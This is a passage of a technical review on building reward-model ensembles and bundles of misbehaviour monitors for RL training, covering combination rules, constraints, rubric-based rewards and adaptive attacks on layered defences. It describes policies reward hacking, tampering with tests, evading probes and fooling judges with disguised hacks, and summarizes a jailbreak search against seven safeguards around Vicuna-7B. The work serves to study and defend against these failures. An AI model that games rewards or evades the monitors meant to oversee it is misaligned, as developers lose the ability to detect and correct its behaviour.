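Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with conservative rules can effectively counter overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Their results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. In both studies, ensembles did better than single reward models but did not reliably prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

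The biggest difference is where the errors came from. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the same 7-billion-parameter model labelled the data and judged the results, so if it favoured lists, lists counted as real quality. The remaining errors were failures to imitate that model, including the effects of randomly flipped labels, which have no connection to length or format. Such errors can differ a lot between seeds, so a conservative rule can remove some of them. When human raters provide the labels, every reward model trained on their choices can pick up the same habits.

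Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence at several KL weights. They point out that Coste and colleagues measured reward and distance during training, when a policy may not yet have fully optimized its reward. Longer training gives a policy more time to find a weakness that the reward models share.

Finally, the researchers looked for failures in different ways. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and long summaries by reading the outputs, then counting the features that had changed. They also had a separate language model, PaLM 2, compare responses. This revealed more hacking than the larger reward model did, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on their large reward model, which couldn't reveal its own biases.

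A developer of monitors is likely to face both errors specific to individual monitors and errors the monitors share. If probes differ only in their seeds, a conservative rule may remove many individual mistakes. If judges all accept a neat explanation of a hack, switching from the mean to the highest score would change little. A theorem on ensembles in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the average of $n$ reward models has no bias, the resulting policy approaches the true optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows. If the models share a bias, the policy still converges, but to the optimum for the biased reward.

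### Averaging judges from different developers

Models from different families might share fewer weaknesses than five copies of one reward model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this on school mathematics problems. They asked four language models from different families whether each answer was correct and used the average log probability of "Yes" as the reward. One of the four was the model being trained, and the other three stayed fixed.

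The averaged reward was smoother than the reward from the policy alone, but training ended in the same late collapse, with reward rising while accuracy fell. The policy had learned formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. This happened even though averaging logarithms already gives a low score extra influence. If three evaluators give a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the plain average is 75%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 31%.

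Giving the evaluator a few correct answers worked much better than adding three more evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts used the policy as its own evaluator and showed it the correct answers to 1% of the training problems as it evaluated. Accuracy declined only slightly over a long run, and with 10% it remained stable. Few tasks outside mathematics have such clear answers, but developers who can check some responses exactly may gain more from doing so than from adding another evaluator.

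Averaging can also weaken the benefit of a good judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer medical questions, with language models grading each answer against a list of criteria. The policy scored 0.296 on a medical benchmark when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek V3.1, and 0.307 with the average of the two judges' scores. On a fixed test, *SLMJury* (2026) reports almost no benefit from voting. The best panel of three small judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone.

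Liu and colleagues did better by removing the training signal from responses on which the two judges disagreed strongly. If the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the response received the average reward of its group, so its advantage was zero. This affected about 5% of responses and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above that of the best single judge. If the same rule were applied to two monitors, training would neither reinforce nor discourage a hack that only one of them detected.

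They also weighted each judge by its confidence. From the probabilities a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, they calculated its expected rating $E$ and variance $V$, and gave it a weight of $1/(1+V)$. For example, a judge that puts all its probability on 2 has a weight of 1, and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 has an expected rating of 4 and a weight of 0.5. Their combined rating is 2.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3. With a different pair of judges, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, this weighting alone scored 0.330, below DeepSeek alone. Combined with dropping disagreements, it scored 0.364, the best result in the experiment.

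That result needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark. The gain was much smaller on graduate-level science questions with fixed answers, where the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. Neither method addresses a preference that both judges share. In a comparison of four single judges, training with any of them lengthened the policy's average medical answer from about 1,600 characters to between 3,000 and 4,700.

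### Merging the models instead of the scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to run as one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different settings and data orders, then average their weights into a single reward model. This works only because their common starting point leaves the networks similar enough to combine. Averaging the weights of networks trained from scratch would generally not produce a working model.

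Averaging weights also affects errors differently from averaging scores. In a simplified mathematical model, Ramé and colleagues suppose that each fine-tuning run learns a given feature with probability $p$. When they average the scores of many runs, the feature's influence is proportional to $p$. When they average the weights, it is proportional to $p^2$, because averaging dilutes the feature in each of two successive layers. A feature that only a fifth of the runs learn therefore keeps 20% of its influence when scores are averaged and 4% when weights are averaged. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods.

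This should make weight averaging better at removing features that only one training run happens to learn, and experiments support this. With 25% of the labels flipped, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. A policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. But overoptimization eventually set in. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed it but did not raise the peak quality. By the same mathematics, averaging would not remove a preference for long answers that every run learns.

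In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create variety inside one reward model. They copy parts of the network into eight "experts" and train them on preference data, with one expert handling every input so that the other seven can specialise. They then merge all eight into a network of the original size. Scoring took the same time with the merged model as with an ordinary reward model, and 4.04 times as long with an ensemble of four.

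In tests with a small language model, the best versions generally kept the policy's quality higher during training than ensembles or weight averaging did, as judged by a larger reward model, though quality still declined after its peak. In direct comparisons of the final policies, the best version won 22.0% of the time and lost 17.6% against an ensemble that used the mean, with the rest tied. Against an ensemble that used the minimum, it won 28.3% and lost 11.5%. The mean thus seems to have worked better than the minimum here, as it did for Eisenstein and colleagues, even though Fu and Xue largely followed the training procedure of Coste and colleagues.

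Merging suits probes or reward models with the same structure. It can't combine a probe with a language model that reads text, although that kind of mix is the most likely to expose a disguised hack. It also leaves only one score, so the developer can't see disagreements between the monitors that might have pointed to a problem.

### Comparing bundles at the same total penalty

Adding monitors often increases the total penalty, and a larger penalty can reduce hacking by itself. Suppose one monitor catches 70% of hacks, wrongly flags 5% of good responses and imposes a penalty of 3 per flag. The average penalty is 2.1 for a hack and 0.15 for a good response. If a developer adds two similar monitors and sums the three penalties, the averages triple to 6.3 and 0.45. One monitor with a penalty of 9 would have the same averages, so a fair experiment has to compare the three monitors with that one.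 The three monitors have an advantage if their misses are independent, because only 2.7% of hacks then escape every penalty, instead of 30%.

Taking the mean of the three flags keeps the average penalty the same as for one monitor. Other ways of combining the flags can raise it, even when the penalty's weight stays at 3. If the full penalty applies whenever at least one monitor flags the response, the average penalty is 2.92 for a hack and 0.43 for a good response.

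When Wong and colleagues trained against single monitors, larger penalties were associated with less hacking but also more evasion of probes. If training against a bundle of monitors produces the same pattern, the larger penalty alone may explain it.

Matching the average penalty is difficult because most responses early in training contain no hack, so the average mostly reflects false alarms. To match a single monitor on good responses, a bundle that penalizes a response when any monitor flags it would need a penalty of about 1.05 instead of 3. Its average penalty for a hack would then be 1.02, less than half that of the single monitor. Matching the two on known hacks instead gives a penalty of 2.16, but doubles the average penalty on good responses. A better comparison is to train policies at several penalty weights for both the bundle and its best member, then measure which allows less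 hacking at the same level of honest performance.

Ensembles of reward models have a related problem. Their combined score is the whole reward apart from the KL penalty. Averaging tends to shrink the differences between responses' scores, so the same KL weight restrains the policy more. Coste and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the best KL weight for each rule. With noisy labels, the mean needed a weight of 0.1, while the two conservative rules needed only 0.01. If every rule had used the same weight, part of the difference between them would have come from the KL penalty.

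## Setting weights when monitors check different properties

Suppose a bundle of monitors checks a coding policy for honesty, test tampering and readability. The weights on their scores determine how much of one property the policy can give up to gain more of another. Combining the scores doesn't cancel errors, as it can in an ensemble that predicts one quantity. Some trade-off is usually unavoidable because, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) notes, in general no single policy maximises every reward. For example, comments can make code easier to read, but each one could make a false claim.

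### What a weighted sum allows

The usual method is a fixed weighted sum, $R=\sum_i w_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the score for property $i$ and higher is better. If honesty and readability have equal weights, a gain of 0.3 in readability offsets a loss of 0.3 in honesty. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show how a weighted sum can go wrong even when every score is accurate. They trained models on mathematics problems with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. A correct answer that fails the other two checks scores [1, 0, 0], and a wrong answer that only has the right format scores [0, 1, 0]. Both get a total reward of 1, and the update uses only that total.

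The policy learned format and length more easily than mathematics. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length scores together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. As these became more common, fewer groups contained a correct answer for training to reinforce.

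The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests, each out of 100. The adaptive method raises the weight of any score that is lower than the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

| Model and weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
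| DeepSeek-Math-7B, before training | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, fixed equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

Qwen3-4B averaged 75.4 across the three scores with fixed weights and 66.8 with the other method, but it solved far fewer problems with fixed weights. DeepSeek-Math-7B became more accurate with both methods, so a fixed sum doesn't always sacrifice the hardest property.

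Adaptive weights could be risky for misbehaviour monitors. Once tampering is rare, the tampering monitor's score is high and stable, so a method like this would lower that monitor's weight, and tampering might become worthwhile again.

Another option is to give tampering more weight than everything else combined. If every score lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are 3, 1 and 1, a drop from 1 to 0 on tampering lowers the total by 3, and the other two scores can add at most 2. But a drop of 0.3 on tampering lowers the total by only 0.9, which better readability can still offset.

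### Constraints with adjustable multipliers

A constraint sets a limit instead of a price. The developer might ask for the highest task reward with at most 1% of responses flagged for tampering. Let $C_k$ be 1 if monitor $k$ flags a response and 0 otherwise, and let $d_k$ be the limit on its average. The standard way to train under such limits is to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C_k]-d_k\big).$$

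Each multiplier $\lambda_k$ acts as a penalty weight, but it changes during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a version for GRPO that adjusts the multipliers after each batch. For a limit on flags, the rule is

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat C_k-d_k)\big),$$

where $\hat C_k$ is the share of the batch that the monitor flagged and $\eta$ is a step size. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the limit is 1% and the monitor flags 21% of responses, the multiplier rises by 0.1 per step. After 30 such steps it has risen by 3. Better readability can offset the penalty for a while, but the penalty keeps growing as long as the monitor flags too many responses. If flags stop completely, the multiplier falls by only 0.005 per step.

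Some properties don't need a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed weights for soft objectives with adjustable multipliers for hard constraints. In the coding bundle, readability could have a fixed weight, and tampering could have a limit.

However, the limit applies to flags, so it doesn't count tampering that the monitor misses. A rising multiplier also increases the reward for evading the monitor. And because the limit applies to an average, the policy could concentrate all its permitted flags on the hardest problems.

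If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of good responses, even a perfectly behaved policy exceeds a 1% limit. The multiplier then keeps rising until the policy avoids whatever triggers the false alarms or stops making serious attempts, as happened under heavy penalties in Wong and colleagues' coding runs. A limit near the monitor's false-positive rate on good responses would be safer than one near zero.

GRPO adds a further complication because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if the trainer adds up the components first and normalises the total, the effective multiplier becomes

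$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of monitor $k$'s flags within the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the total. In a group of 16, $\sigma_k$ is 0.24 if the monitor flags one response and 0.5 if it flags eight, so the same multiplier has different effects. Raising one multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, and with it the size of every other component's contribution.

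Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each component separately and then apply the multipliers. In a simple grid world with 1% limits on stepping in lava and on running low on battery, this made training more stable. They also report better adherence to the limits in driving and mathematics tasks. Separate normalisation has a drawback for misbehaviour monitors. If a monitor flags only one response in a group of 16, that response gets a component of −3.9 before the multiplier, even if the flag is wrong.

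### The point where a higher score stops helping

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop training from pushing each score beyond the point where it still tracked quality. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of a human reply. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned the line and the human reply the same intent, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

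The researchers measured quality with six other automatic metrics, three for wording and three for diversity. They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. For both rewards, quality rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. They call the reward level at which quality peaked a proxy point.

The peak for one reward depends on what happens to the other. Suppose that true quality is

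$$Q=x+y-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two scores. Quality is highest when both are 1. If training on $x$ alone also raises $y$ by half as much, $Q=1.5x-0.625x^2$, which peaks at $x=1.2$. The peak comes late because $y$ is still improving. If training on $x$ instead lowers $y$ by half as much, the peak comes at $x=0.4$. In both cases, the separate experiment gives the wrong target for training on the two rewards together.

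Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards to find the pair of reward values where quality was highest. This pair differed from the values where quality peaked for each reward separately, and it worked better as a target. Targets 10% below it gave faster early progress but lower final quality, and targets 10% above it also reduced quality.

They compared several ways of using the targets, which were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent:

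- Standard PPO maximised a fixed weighted sum with a KL penalty.
- One constrained method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring both rewards to reach at least their targets.
- A second also kept the policy close, but required the rewards to equal their targets. Its multipliers could become negative, so that training pushed a reward down when it was too high.
- A third maximised the weighted sum while keeping both rewards at or below their targets.

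The two methods that kept the policy close to the original model gave the best quality. The one with exact targets did slightly better, perhaps because the other let the intent reward drift above its target. The exact-target method also maintained its quality better than standard PPO when the researchers trained both for three times as long. The comparison was reasonably fair because they used ten runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the targets.

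The third method did worse, and its multipliers sometimes swung widely. To see how this can happen, suppose tampering gains 1 point of reward and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. The best policy always tampers when $\lambda$ is below 1 and never does when it is above 1. A limit of 10% lies between those extremes, so the policy and the multiplier can keep pushing each other back and forth. The usual guarantee covers only their averages over training, but the developer deploys one particular policy.

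Finding the targets required repeated access to the measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusted the targets during a single run, which achieved strong results with much less computation. But they tested only one small model and two rewards, and they chose their quality measure because it showed overoptimization. The experiment is good evidence that limits can help when the targets are known, but weak evidence about how well they would work with many monitors and no reliable measure of quality.

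### Properties that no monitor checks

Neither weights nor constraints protect a property that the reward leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a person cares about $L$ properties, but the reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the properties, and each property has a minimum value.

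Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted property is at its minimum there. If an omitted property were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded property, and get a higher reward, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a policy has three units of effort to divide between properties $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the true value of its work is $\sqrt a+\sqrt b+\sqrt c$. The reward is the same sum but may leave out some of the terms.

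| Properties rewarded | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.45 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Effort on $c$ falls to zero whether training rewards $a$ alone or both $a$ and $b$, but adding $b$ still raises the true value. Whether partial training beats no training depends on the untrained policy. If that policy puts half a unit of effort into each property, its true value is 2.12. Rewarding $a$ alone lowers this value, while rewarding both $a$ and $b$ raises it.

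The square root limits the damage, because work with no $c$ still has some value. If $c$ is indispensable, a logarithm describes the value better. Let the true value be $\ln a+\ln b+\ln c$, with the reward again using some of the same terms. An even split gives a value of 0. As effort on an omitted property approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so in the next table we assume that each omitted property always gets a small amount of effort.

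| Effort left on each omitted property | True value, rewarding $a$ | True value, rewarding $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.58 | −1.56 |
| 0.01 | −8.12 | −3.80 |
| 0.0001 | −17.32 | −8.40 |

The untrained policy has a value of −2.08 on this scale. Rewarding two properties improves on that if 0.1 units of effort remain on $c$, but makes the policy worse if only 0.01 remain. Rewarding two is always better than rewarding one, but both get worse without limit as the remaining effort shrinks.

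Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition for such losses. For every level $u$, the set of achievable states whose true value is at least $u$ must be closed and bounded, so pushing any property far enough is either impossible or brings the value below $u$. This condition holds if and only if, for every $u$, every partial reward and every omitted property, optimisation eventually brings the value down to $u$ or lower whenever that property's minimum is low enough. The logarithmic example meets the condition if each property is measured by the logarithm of its effort, which has no minimum. In the square-root example, no property can fall below zero, so the loss stays limited.

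These theorems assume complete optimisation and a policy that gives the omitted properties no weight. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes the second assumption by letting the policy partly follow the developer's real goals, and still finds that the policy puts too little effort into unmeasured properties. But suppose $c$ keeps half its proper weight while $a$ and $b$ keep their full weights. In the square-root example, the policy then spends 0.33 units on $c$, and the true value is 2.89. In the logarithmic example, it spends 0.6 units, and the true value is −0.15 instead of falling without limit. Even a fairly weak tendency to value an unmeasured property can therefore prevent the worst outcomes, if training doesn't remove that tendency.

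Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as policies use more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of pairs creates a new property to check, such as whether one tool's output is suitable for the other. If evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of properties covered tends to zero. This depends on each property needing its own share of that effort. A general judge of overall quality might cover many properties at once, though less reliably.

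Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted properties at their starting values. A KL penalty is a crude way to attempt this, since it discourages useful changes too. The other is to update the reward regularly so that it covers the properties where extra resources currently add most value. In the square-root example, $c$ becomes such a property as it approaches zero. But the developer has to notice the decline early enough, and improvement is guaranteed only if the changes between updates are small.

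### Evidence from training on rubrics

Rubrics offer a practical test of this theory. A rubric lists weighted criteria for answering one prompt, such as mentioning a particular side effect. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the judge from omissions in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a much stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then checked the results.

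With the weak judge, the policy increasingly exploited judging errors. Among medical criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also measures reward hacking by having a stronger judge mark the same criteria. This comparison can reveal a judge's mistakes, but it can't reveal that the criteria leave out a property.

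To find omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training, with and without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated several qualities on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
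|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can meet more presence criteria by adding material, and the rubrics rarely penalise material that is wrong or irrelevant. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more false claims.

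A stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, so some of the apparent shift to unmeasured properties may have come from poor judging. The researchers ran each set-up only once and did not change the mix of criteria, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the remaining decline. But the same panel preferred different models with and without the rubric, so the rubric left out something that mattered to the panel.

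The result was more favourable on HealthBench, a standard medical benchmark, where the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76% of their weight rewards the presence of content, so a good score is weak evidence that the policy avoided the same problem.

Including a property in the reward may not be enough if the property has little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts and grouped the rubric criteria into five broad properties, such as factual reliability and communication style. The total score kept rising while scores on conciseness criteria fell. They then compared several rewards using Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answer quality, and averaged the scores over the last third of training.

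| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 |
| Weighted total of the rubric | 67.4 |
| Equal average of the properties | 64.8 |
| Weighted total, with half the criteria dropped at random | 69.5 |
| Each property normalised separately, then averaged | 72.5 |
| Overall preference score, without the rubric | 77.1 |
| Sum of rubric and preference scores | 78.1 |
| Normalised properties plus the part of the preference score they don't explain | 79.6 |

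Giving the properties equal weights made the result worse than leaving the rubric alone, because properties with widely varying scores dominated the average. Normalising the scores first worked much better, which supports the order of steps that Girgis and colleagues recommend. Responses were shorter throughout with this method than with the ordinary total, but their average length still grew by 37% between steps 400 and 600, compared with 38% for the ordinary total.

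The preference score comes from a reward model that rates the whole response, so it can cover properties that the rubric omits. The best method first uses the rubric scores to predict the preference score, then adds only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This avoids rewarding the same property twice. But Arena-Hard also measures overall preference, so it may favour policies trained on a similar score.

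## Testing the bundle before use: lessons from adversarial examples

Once a developer has chosen the monitors, the combination rule and the weights, the bundle may still fail in training. The experiments with single monitors showed that accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to whether it will. Researchers who defend image classifiers have faced a similar problem since 2013. Many combined several weak defences, hoping to get a strong one, and other researchers then searched for inputs that defeated the whole combination.

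### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model misclassify it. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, it is a changed image $x+\delta$ for which $f(x+\delta)\neq y$, with the size of $\delta$ kept within a fixed limit. A common limit lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps out of 255, a change people rarely notice.

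An adversarial example for one model often fools another, even one with a different design. Researchers call this transfer. The gradient of a model's loss (a measure of its error) shows which small changes to an image raise the loss fastest. If two models' gradients point in similar directions, a change that misleads one tends to mislead the other. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that models trained separately often end up with similar internal features, which makes transfer easier. For monitors, the equivalent is a disguise that gets a hack past several of them at once.

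### Weak defences in combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations of defences with an adaptive search, which takes the whole defence into account. The developers of these defences had used static tests, which ignore the defence.

- Feature squeezing compares a classifier's answers for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. Reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few.
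- An ensemble of specialists adds classifiers that each handle a subset of the classes to one general classifier. It treats an image as suspicious if they disagree.
- The last combination joined three detectors that nobody had designed to work together, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it.

The table shows the average size of the change the search needed. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

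| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest component alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three unrelated detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing was 99.74% accurate in a static test, but the adaptive search defeated it on every image. On CIFAR-10, its combination of methods was easier to defeat than colour reduction alone. The three unrelated detectors are the closest match to a bundle of monitors that penalises a model when any one of them flags it. Combining the detectors increased the change to an image needed to fool them by about 60%, but people still couldn't see the change.

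He et al. also measured transfer between the three detectors. Images that fooled one of them, a statistical test on the network's last hidden layer, fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Images that fooled those two detectors fooled the statistical test 96% and 92% of the time. Even the low rates don't show that each detector will catch the images that fool the others, because they describe images made to fool one detector. A search against all three can find images that no search against one would have produced.

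### Ensembles trained to be different

Pang and colleagues tried to prevent transfer by training an ensemble's networks to differ only in how they spread probability over the wrong labels, since networks that disagreed about the right label would be less accurate. For a picture of a dog, one network might split the probability it doesn't give to dog among car, frog and ship, and another among plane, truck and cat. For two networks, the measure of diversity is $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between their lists of wrong-label probabilities. It is 0 if the lists are proportional and 1 if they don't overlap.

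An ensemble of three networks trained this way classified 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in one of the paper's adversarial tests, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the evaluation with the same network weights and the same limit on changes to the images, and accuracy fell to 0%. The original searches had stopped after only ten steps, before they converged. Running one of them to convergence with better settings was enough to reduce accuracy to 10%. Pang and colleagues had also used several search methods, but three were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too, so a set of tests can share a blind spot just as a set of monitors can.

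Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defences and substantially weakened all of them, although nearly all of the developers had tried their own adaptive tests. Two more of these defences were ensembles. In one, each network answered a different yes-or-no question about the image's class, and accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other combined networks with different numerical precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023), Philippon and Gagné improved the first design and found that their version resisted adaptive tests better than ordinary ensembles did.

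### A corrected evaluation

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a different defence, which gives one network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and reads a prediction from many of its layers. For each class, the defence rescales the layers' scores and takes one of the highest instead of the average, so that no single layer can decide the result.

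Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reproduced the defence's results with a standard set of tests. In these tests, it classified 62% of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Tests adapted to the defence reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The standard tests missed the defence's weaknesses because the noise and the combination rule had made the gradient a poor guide to them.

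An earlier version of that evaluation had reported accuracy near zero because a bug allowed image changes up to 20 times the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. In the corrected results, accuracy still drops a lot, but the ensemble keeps some real protection.

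Fort found that some successful changes within the limit also altered what people saw. When a lecture audience had to choose from a few labels, most people classified an altered house as a road, as the model did. This demonstration used only two images, but it suggests asking whether a search can satisfy the whole bundle of monitors only by changing the response so much that it becomes honest. If so, the bundle is working as intended.

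### Safeguards around a language model

In the most relevant recent test, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, and searched for wordings that would make the model comply with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included two probes, a filter for unlikely text and a guard model, which is a language model trained to recognise harmful content. A request got through only if every safeguard accepted it.

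| Set-up | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% |
| Best single safeguard other than the guard model | 65% |
| Six safeguards without the guard model, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| The same six, tested together | 57% |

The prediction counts the requests that defeated all six safeguards when the researchers tested each one separately. It overstated the protection, as did the corresponding prediction for each of the four pairs they tested. None of the pairs did better than its stronger member. Luck probably explains part of the overstatement, because any one search can miss a weakness, and the prediction treats a request as blocked if even one of the six searches failed.

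The guard model provided nearly all of the full set's protection. Adding the other six safeguards gave no measurable improvement but raised the share of harmless requests that went unanswered from 26% to 83%. Testing the safeguards separately would have predicted only 60%. One probe had an AUC of 0.93 on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts but blocked none of the optimised ones. Even the guard model's strength depended on the test, since a different kind of search got 19% of requests through with a thirtieth of the budget.

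Plain ensembles are also unreliable in other fields. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that ensembles for detecting network intrusions did worse than some individual models on transferred adversarial examples.

### When differences between members help

Ensembles can help if no small change to an input misleads all of their members. *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) proves limits on how well adversarial examples transfer between two models, based on the models' smoothness and the cosine similarity $S$ of their gradients. $S$ is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A model is smoother if it has a lower $\beta$, the fastest rate at which its gradient can change as the input changes.

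A simplified version of their argument shows why both matter. Suppose the gradients have length at most $B$ and the change has size $\varepsilon$. The best compromise is a change halfway between the two gradients, so at least one model's loss rises by no more than

$$\varepsilon B\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}+\frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

The table gives this limit when $\varepsilon$ and $B$ are both 1.

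| Gradients | Very smooth models, $\beta=0.2$ | Less smooth models, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| At right angles | 0.81 | 1.71 |
| Opposite directions | 0.10 | 1.00 |

For models that aren't smooth, the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of what happens a short distance away, so different gradients guarantee little. The benefit of adding members also grows slowly. With $K$ gradients all at right angles, the first term becomes $\varepsilon B/\sqrt K$, so it takes four members to halve that term.

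Yang and colleagues' experiments fit this theory. In one test on CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only to have different gradients classified 0% of altered images correctly, Pang and colleagues' method 9.0%, and an ensemble trained to be smooth as well as to have different gradients 50.5%. Doubling the limit on changes to the images cut the best ensemble's accuracy to 15.1%. These figures come from the developers of the best-scoring method, and other ensembles had looked just as good before independent tests.

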